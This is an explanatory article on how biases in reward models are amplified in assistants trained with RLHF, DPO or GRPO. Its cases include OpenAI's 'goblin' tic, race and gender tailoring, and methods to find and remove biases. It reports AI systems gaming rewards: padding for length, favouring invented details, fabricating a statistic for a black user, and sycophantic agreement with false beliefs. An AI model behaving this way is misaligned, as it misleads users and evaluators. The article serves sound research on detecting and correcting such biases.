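On the Bradley-Terry scale, exp(r(A) − r(B)) equals the odds that a rater prefers A to B. Training therefore multiplies the assistant's starting odds of producing A rather than B by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β.

Word-rich abstracts had a slight lead of 52.4% to 47.6% in Juzek and Ward's experiment, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.096. Suppose a reward model had learned exactly this preference, and the two kinds of abstract started out equally likely.

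| β | Increase in the odds of the word-rich abstract | Its share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 times | 72% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 times | 87% |
| 0.02 | 122 times | 99% |

At β = 0.05, a lead that few people would notice among raters becomes almost seven to one in the assistant.

Real training may produce a much smaller increase, partly because many developers use a stronger penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, has the same ideal solution, and its inventors recommend β = 0.1, according to *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026). Developers also combine rewards. If this reward made up half of the total, the gap would halve, and the increase at β = 0.05 would drop from 6.8 times to 2.6 times. A second reward that scored the same abstracts 0.1 points lower would cancel the effect.

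Developers also stop training long before the assistant reaches the ideal solution. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, the penalty's strength, β, is only 0.001, on scores rescaled so that the answers to each prompt have a standard deviation of 1. At that strength, the formula would multiply an answer's odds by 22,000 for a lead of one hundredth of a standard deviation. Training stopped after 1,000 steps, presumably far short of that point. With such a weak penalty, the length of training probably limits a bias's growth more than β does.

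*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) tested amplification directly, using formatting instead of words. The researchers added a small amount of data (about 1.4%) favouring lists or bold type to a reward model's training data, then used the resulting reward models to train assistants with DPO. Training strengthened the starting model's existing habits of using lists and bold type, and the bold type habit became stronger when the reward model's data included extra bold type. But both habits also grew with the reward model that had no added data, so leaving out such examples isn't enough to prevent the problem.

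Length is the most common case, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). When longer answers score higher, assistants pad their text with repeated statements and empty phrases.

With most commercial assistants, outsiders can see that some words became more common after training, such as "nuanced" in Llama or words of certainty in OpenAI's early RLHF models, but they can't check whether a reward favoured those words. One developer checked this itself and published the result.

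### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began overusing the words "goblin" and "gremlin" with GPT-5.1, in November 2025. After users complained that the model was too familiar, OpenAI began looking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to count those words too. Since GPT-5.1's launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. By the formula above, a lead of only about 0.1 points at β = 0.1 would produce an increase like the one for "goblin".

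OpenAI didn't find the numbers alarming at the time. Mentions of creatures became more common still after GPT-5.4 came out, and a second analysis found that most came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT let users choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

The personality's instructions to use playful language explain part of this. To see whether training also contributed, OpenAI compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

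The answers with and without "goblin" weren't matched pairs, and those with it were probably more playful throughout. The reward may have favoured that playfulness rather than the word. Replacing "goblin" with another word and scoring the same answers again would show how much of the bonus came from the word itself. OpenAI describes the rewards for creature metaphors as "particularly high" but doesn't say how high.

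OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training the use of creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without them. According to the formula, answers without the instructions shouldn't have changed, because the best possible assistant's answers to one prompt don't depend on the rewards for another. But a real assistant uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an adjustment made under one prompt can change its answers to others.

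OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. This is the most likely explanation, though another reward with the same bias could have produced the same pattern. A training run without the Nerdy reward would have shown which explanation was right, but the post doesn't describe one.

Fine-tuning then reinforced the habit, because OpenAI reused the model's own answers as training data, and some of the highly rewarded ones contained the word "goblin". The KL penalty does not prevent this, because it only keeps an assistant close to its starting model, and the next starting model already uses the word more. If two rounds of training each multiplied the odds of the word by 6.8, and the second started from the model the first produced, the odds would increase about 47 times in total.

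A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" turned out to be appropriate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had started before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

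As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as banning talk of creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Such an instruction can suppress a habit but leaves the model itself unchanged. (OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for anyone who wants the goblins back.)

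OpenAI never says that it trained the Nerdy reward on human preferences. The reward could instead have come from a language model that judged answers against a description of the style. The case is therefore good evidence of how a bias about words spreads once a reward contains it, but it doesn't show that raters' choices create such biases. The evidence also comes from OpenAI's account of its own product, and outsiders can't check the counts.

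No public count of creature words seems to exist for any model after GPT-5.5, so it's unclear how well the filtering worked. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. OpenAI's September note on GPT-6 Sol and Luna addresses stock phrasing with side-by-side examples, but companies choose such examples themselves. Users report both clearer prose and the same habits as before.

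Even a careful count can go out of date without notice. In September, for example, Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with a less repetitive version under the same name.

Training a model to have a certain personality can affect more than its vocabulary. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates on consequential tasks were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', and they agreed with false beliefs more often, especially when the user expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks didn't drop, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these problems. The experiment didn't use a reward model, so it doesn't show how high scores for affectionate words would affect an assistant.

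### Race and gender in the prompt

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* examines whether training on a reward model makes an assistant treat people differently. The researchers built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they say black or white, or female or male. For 1,737 of the pairs, a language model following a written policy judged that the difference shouldn't affect the answer. For example, a white person and a black person who ask how to reach a savings goal should get the same advice.

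The team first tested the reward model, a Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B. A small assistant wrote 16 answers to each of these prompts, and the reward model scored every answer under both versions. The team kept only answers without racial or gendered words that would need changing between versions, so the reward model read the same answer both times.

| | Race: white minus black | Gender: male minus female |
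|---|---|---|
| Average difference in score | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| For answers written to the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| For answers written to the black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |
| Share of comparisons in which the white or male prompt scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |

The average difference of about 0.24 has no effect on training by itself, because a bonus shared by every answer to a prompt cancels out.

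The difference between the second and third rows doesn't cancel. If an answer written to the white prompt and one written to the black prompt tied under the black prompt, these averages imply that the first would lead by 0.331 − 0.153 = 0.178 points under the white prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula would then predict that raters choose it 54% of the time. For gender, the corresponding lead is 0.291 points, and the predicted rate is 57%. The reward model gives higher scores to slightly different answers for different people, even when race and gender are irrelevant to the question, so training pushes the assistant to write differently for them.

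To test how these biases affect an assistant, the researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 10,000 prompts in conversations that never refer to a person, so that it would start with as little bias as possible. They then trained it on the reward model's scores with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely.

The assistant's scores on neutral questions improved, but it treated the groups less equally. The gap between groups grew on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Three language models also judged its longer answers and rated them lower than before on keeping the same substance and tone across groups, assuming the same level of ability, and avoiding unrequested remarks about race or gender.

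The researchers also compared answers written for one group with answers written for the other. They swapped words such as "she" and "he" where necessary and scored both sets under the same prompt. The two sets scored almost the same before reinforcement learning, but afterwards the answers written for the group in the prompt scored higher. The assistant had learned from the reward model's scores to tailor its answers to the group.

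After training, the same assistant did better on BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes, so a developer who relied on that test would have seen no problem.

The team also tried four changes to the training. The most successful one compares the two sets of answers under the same prompt, as in the check above, and corrects the rewards when one set scores higher on average. This preserved most of the improvement in helpfulness and gave the most equal treatment in longer answers. All four changes slowed the growth of the bias, but none stopped it.

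One of the less successful changes rewarded the assistant for giving each next word a similar probability under both prompts. In one sample, that assistant still treated the two savers unequally. It told the white saver that race has no bearing on saving, but it pointed the black saver to Black-led institutions and claimed that black people who save regularly reach their goals 70% faster than those who don't, a statistic it probably made up.

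The study covers one reward model and one small assistant, and the three judges agreed only modestly beyond chance (0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). It also didn't include a comparison with a reward model that ignores race and gender, so some of the growth in bias could have come from the assistant learning to write fuller answers, which leave more room for differences. But three of the four changes altered only how training used the scores, and these three reduced the bias, so the reward model is probably part of the cause.

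### Do assistants avoid words that score low?

Christian and Kirk's team warned that low scores for the names of social groups might lead assistants to avoid those groups altogether. No published experiment seems to test this directly, either for group names or for sexual terms. To do so, researchers could train two assistants from the same starting model, using reward models that differ only in how they score such words. They would then give both assistants prompts that call for the words without containing them, such as a request for a short history of civil rights, and count how often each assistant used them. Christian and colleagues' prediction that assistants will pick up the reward models' top-ranked value words is also untested, and the same design would work for it.

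The low scores probably can't carry over to assistants in full. In the invented example of harmlessness data, a group's name lowered an answer's score by 0.85 points. If that penalty applied everywhere, then under the formula with β = 0.1, the ideal assistant's odds of naming the group would be about 5,000 times lower. Yet assistants do discuss Jewish history and gay rights when people ask about them. So either the penalty is much smaller in relevant answers, something else outweighs it, or training stops far short of the ideal. Assistants could still avoid naming a group where it's harder to notice, such as by leaving it out of a list.

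Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) came closest to a test in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, though they studied how models portray transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people, not whether models mention them. They examined two Pythia and two Llama models, each as a base model, after instruction tuning, after DPO, and after both. For DPO, they used preference data that included Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and set β to 0.1.

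Each model continued sentences such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and a classifier labelled the continuations as positive, neutral or negative towards the person. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the continuations were negative towards gender-diverse people than towards people with a binary gender.

| Model | Base model | DPO only | Instruction tuning only | Instruction tuning, then DPO |
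|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 8.0 | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 9.5 | 12.3 | 13.1 |

DPO had no consistent effect. After instruction tuning, it clearly widened the gap for Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B and changed little for the other two. On its own, it narrowed the gap for both Pythia models and more than doubled it for Llama 13B. (The paper counts three models whose gap narrowed significantly under DPO alone, which must include Llama 7B, but that model's change of 0.2 points is well within the margin of error.)

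The "negative" label also covers both insults and descriptions of discrimination. In one example, Llama 13B wrote after DPO that a bigender person was "living a lie", which is an insult, and that she feared her bosses would find out and fire her, which is discrimination that such people do face.

Ovalle and colleagues also measured the implicit reward, which is how much DPO had raised or lowered the probability of a text. They used 15,600 pairs of stigmatising sentences, such as a claim that a group is unfit for professional work. One sentence in each pair was about a gender-diverse group and the other about a binary one. In seven of the eight DPO-trained models, the sentence about the gender-diverse group had the higher implicit reward significantly more than half the time. The share reached 92% in Llama 13B after both stages of training.

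If DPO had taught these models a general penalty on the names of gender-diverse groups, the result should have been the opposite, so the finding is some evidence that the models don't simply avoid these names. It suggests a different harm, a relative preference for insults about these groups. It doesn't show that the models would write such insults, because DPO may have made both sentences in a pair less likely but reduced the preferred one by less.

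The preference data contained little about these groups. A search for five terms, including "transgender" and "non binary", found 1,043 examples in a Reddit dataset, 250 in Anthropic's data and 12 in the third dataset. Some of Anthropic's examples included insults or sexual material to demonstrate a refusal, and appearing in such contexts could lead a reward model to give a group's name a low score.

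The same study also sampled continuations that were neutral in the base model but became much more negative after DPO. Between 3.8% and 27.3% of them, depending on the model, had shifted to sexual contexts. Because the sample included only continuations that became much more negative, it can't show whether DPO made sexual language rarer overall.

Profanity also ranks near the bottom of the one-word lists. Hindustan Times' *LLMs are developing filthy mouths* reports that the firm Vals searched models' output for one common swear word, its variants and a few milder outbursts. Of 102 models, 88 used none of these. The others swore mostly in their reasoning and rarely in the answers meant for users. The article attributes this restraint to training on human feedback, but the analysis didn't test that explanation.

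A written rule could have the same effect. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, OpenAI's models should avoid swearing by default under its Model Spec, which sets out how they should behave, but the context of a conversation can override this. If a developer gives its raters such a rule, a reward model that gives swear words low scores is doing what the developer asked.

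## Finding and removing biases with automated methods

Most of the tests so far start from a category that a researcher chose, such as hedges or the names of social groups, so they miss biases that nobody thought of. Several methods published in 2026 use a language model to guess at possible biases, then check its guesses against the reward model's scores.

### Letting a language model propose the bias

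Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for faults in Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. Their program works in a loop:

1. Six open language models answer prompts on one topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model compares the answers to each prompt and suggests features that the high-scoring ones tend to share.
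3. A third rewrites answers to add each feature, changing as little else as possible, and the reward model scores the new versions.
4. The program keeps the most promising features, asks for variations on them and tests again.

Good features should raise scores, so a rise alone doesn't make a feature a bias. The team therefore asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a stand-in for human raters, to choose between the versions with and without each feature. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average score but Claude prefers the version with it less than half the time.

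The strangest finding came from prompts asking for political opinions. One sampled answer happened to contain a typo, which eventually led the program to a fault that few people would have thought to test for.

| Round | Feature added | Average change in score | How often Claude preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
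| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

More worryingly, when a user asked about an event that never happened, the reward model favoured answers with an unsourced quotation from an official. In a broader test, adding specific false details to answers raised their scores by 2.52 points on average, while Claude preferred the answers with these details only 16% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of that size predicts that raters would choose the answer with the false details about 93% of the time.

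A program that tries hundreds of features will find some by chance. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues retested the remaining features on new prompts, using rewriting models from three companies and a correction for the number of features tested. They also removed duplicates and harmless features by hand. These steps left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. In a final test on unseen prompts with a stricter threshold, 10 of the 17 passed for both the reward model and Claude.

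To save money, the team usually compared the rewritten answer with the original instead of with a second rewrite, so the results could include a general effect of rewriting. That effect can't be a large bonus for every rewrite, since adding typos lowered the score. The results also depend on Claude's judgment. For example, one of the 17 candidates is suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory, which many people would call good advice.

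### Testing in both directions

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to suggest behaviours that might explain why one answer scored higher than another. The model reads both answers and is told which scored higher. A rewriting model then adds a suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passes only if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The team trained the explainer further, using both passed and failed suggestions as preference data.

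After this training, 38% to 48% of suggestions passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's suggestions. An irrelevant edit that moved scores up or down at random would pass both tests about 25% of the time, so a pass on a single pair of answers is weak evidence, and a feature has to recur across many pairs.

The team identified six possible biases from 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. The team's examples are all based on the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

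- Polished or prestigious language turns this into "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%."
- Quantified uncertainty adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" that performance will stay close to the estimate.
- Assertive wording changes "can expect" to "should expect".

The other three are padding, repeating the user's own details, and bringing in neighbouring topics.

A reward for quantified uncertainty can coexist with a penalty on hedges, because a hedge like "I'm not sure" signals ignorance, while a percentage suggests that someone has done a calculation. In the example, the question gives no basis for calculating the 80–90%. An assistant trained on such a reward could learn to make up precise error bars. Four other reward models had no clear preference on average for jargon, which is close to polished language, so the finding about polished language may not extend far beyond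 RM-Mistral-7B.

Even a two-way test can attribute a change in score to the wrong feature. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the rewriter added a direct answer to a muddled reply that said cattle have wings, and the score rose from 0.297 to 3.031. But the added answer was "No—cattle cannot fly", so the correction, rather than the directness, may have raised the score.

In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) used a method that doesn't involve rewriting. They trained a language model to write a grading guide that leads a second model to choose the same answers as a reward model. They applied it to OpenAI's own reward models, which outsiders can't examine. One was trained on judgements from people similar to ChatGPT's users, and its guide listed a preference for a confident, affirming tone and for accepting the user's premise. The other was trained on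 judgements from experts on OpenAI's policies, and its guide penalised invented details. The best guides for the first model matched about 76% of its choices. The guides summarise patterns in a model's choices, but the method doesn't test whether tone alone changes the score. The two groups of raters also saw different prompts and answers, so the differences between the guides may not be due only to who the raters were.

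### Removing a direction

Trying to remove a known bias can reveal what kind of bias it is. Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases from five reward models: three from Skywork (including the one biased toward triple spaces), one from AI2, and the older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa.

A reward model turns each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers. Its last step multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. To find out how a model represents hedging, the team gave it matched answers, some beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others "The answer is". They averaged the lists for each kind and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, pointing from plain answers towards hedged ones. Scaled to length 1, it is called p, and the team removed it from the list h for any new answer with

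h′ = h − α × (p · h) × p.

Here p · h measures how far the answer lies along the direction, and α sets how much of that to remove, so setting α = 1 removes all of it.

Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose the first number tracks correctness, the second tracks hedging, and the score is the first minus 1.5 times the second.

| Answer | Numbers | Score before | Score after |
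|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, hedged | (1, 1) | −0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong, plain | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, hedged | (0, 1) | −1.5 | 0 |

At first, the plain wrong answer scores higher than the hedged correct one. The direction from plain to hedged is (0, 1), so removing it sets the second number to zero, and both correct answers then score higher than both wrong ones. With α = 1.5, a hedged answer's second number would go from 1 to −0.5, and hedging would raise its score by 0.75.

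Changing the weights from (1, −1.5) to (1, 0) would give the same scores. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits the weights at this last step to reduce the influence of attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy.

### Which biases yield

The repair reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models. Before it, all five preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, and hedging the correct answer cut accuracy by 22.6% on average. After it, a model still preferred the plain version when it could distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, but preferred the hedged version when it couldn't. This is better than the tie predicted by the two-number example, so the real models must contain further information about when a hedge is appropriate, outside the direction that the repair removed.

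The method also reduced length bias, although the models erred in opposite ways. The DeBERTa model favoured long answers, while several newer ones gave correct answers lower scores for being wordy, probably because their developers had overcorrected. Fein and colleagues found the direction using school mathematics problems, yet removing it cut the DeBERTa model's correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 on the varied answers of RewardBench 2. A preference for answers in a certain position in a list shrank clearly in three of the models.

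A test of sycophancy used only questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without causing other problems, such as less agreement with users who were right.

The difference makes sense if the penalty for hedging is mostly a fixed deduction for certain phrases, which can be removed without affecting the rest of the judgment. Whether agreement with the user is a good sign depends on whether the user is right, so no fixed correction works for both cases. However, a failed repair is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the examples may have produced a poor direction.

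Fein and colleagues also place model style among the resistant biases. Scores correlated weakly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models, at about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some. They argue that a single direction can't capture this bias because style is mixed up with content. They also cite later work by some of the same researchers, which found that correcting one bias can redirect training pressure towards another.

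The repairs had little effect on average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which stayed at 70.1% after the repair for hedging and fell to 69.3% after the repair for length, for position, or for all three biases together. The paper's statistical test shows only that the loss is below five percentage points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

Removing too much of a bias can make a reward model worse. One test measured the correlation between a reward model's preferred confidence label (low, medium or high) and its correctness. Fully removing the bias toward confident labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in a Qwen-based model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork's Llama-based model. The Llama-based model was originally the best calibrated of the five, so its preference for confident labels probably carried useful information.

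### Switching off neurons or retraining

Shinoda and colleagues also intervene while the model scores an answer, but they change individual neurons. Their method, CIRM, finds neurons whose activity rises or falls with a countable feature: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type, or words shared with the question. It then fixes those neurons, under 2% of the total, at their median values.

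CIRM had very little effect on accuracy. For the reward model that had preferred the false answer about autumn leaves, accuracy on pairs where the better answer was shorter rose by 0.1 percentage points. A simple length penalty raised it by 7.2 points but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on pairs where the better answer was longer. CIRM looked better when the team used the corrected scores to train assistants, which usually won more comparisons than those trained on the original scores. CIRM chooses neurons less precisely than a method using matched pairs, because long and short answers differ in many ways besides length.

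He and colleagues retrained the reward model instead. They took existing preference data, left the chosen answers unchanged, and had GPT-4o add one of the suspected biases to each rejected answer. On a test of resistance to such biases, RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so about 70% of the improvement came from having more data. On a second bias test, the type of data mattered more, with accuracy rising from 69.0% to 70.1% with ordinary data and to 74.5% with the targeted data. Accuracy on a general test fell from 63.5% to 62.2%.

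Adding a feature only to rejected answers teaches the model to penalise the feature rather than ignore it. This may cancel an existing bonus, but enough training would turn the bonus into a penalty. It would be the wrong fix for the low scores of social groups' names, because the suspected cause of those scores is that the names already appear too often in rejected answers. Kumar's team avoided this problem by adding statements of race and gender to chosen and rejected answers at random.

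### Group names, slurs and sexual terms

No one has tried these repairs on the categories with the largest gaps from human rankings. Fein and colleagues say fairness is a bias that is probably hard to remove, but they didn't test it. The closest precedent they cite is a 2020 study in which Ravfogel and colleagues removed directions from a tweet classifier to reduce unwanted biases.

The automated searches are also ill-suited to finding these gaps. Wang and colleagues' 20 topics include neither social groups nor sex, and their program looks for features that a reward model overrates, whereas group names and sexual terms score too low. Swapping the roles of Claude and the reward model would make the program look for underrated features instead, but it would still miss any penalty that Claude shares. When the team planted artificial biases to test what the program missed, it was also less likely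 to suggest features that few of the sampled answers contained.

Removing a direction for group names could also remove a justified distinction. Suppose a reward model represents each answer by two numbers, one for insult and one for mentioning a group, and the score is −2 times the first number, minus the second. The table compares two repairs.

| Answer | Numbers | Original score | After removing (0, 1) | After removing (0.6, 0.8) |
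|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention the group | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the group's ordinary name | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Uses a slur for the group | (1, 1) | −3 | −2 | −0.2 |

If a developer compares sentences that differ only in a neutral mention of the group, the resulting direction is (0, 1). Removing it ends the penalty on the group's name but keeps a two-point penalty on the slur. If the developer instead compares ordinary texts that mention the group with texts that don't, and three quarters of the mentions are slurs, the average difference is (0.75, 1), or (0.6, 0.8) once scaled to length 1. Removing that direction gives the ordinary name an unearned bonus and removes nearly all of the slur's penalty. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted chance that an answer containing the slur loses to one that doesn't mention the group falls from 95% to 55%.

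Carefully matched sentences may not be enough either. If a group's name appeared in abuse so often in the base model's training data that the model represents even a neutral mention as partly insulting, the direction will include some of the insult. Sexual terms are likely to be even harder to correct for, because the same word can be appropriate in an answer about contraception but not in a reply to a child. The right correction therefore depends on the question, as it does with sycophancy.

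A developer who tries such a repair would need to score ordinary names, slurs, and ordinary names used as insults separately, because overall accuracy would hardly reflect the damage. If 1% of a benchmark's items depended on recognising a slur, a reward model that got them all wrong would lose at most one percentage point, well within the five-point margin that Fein and colleagues allowed.
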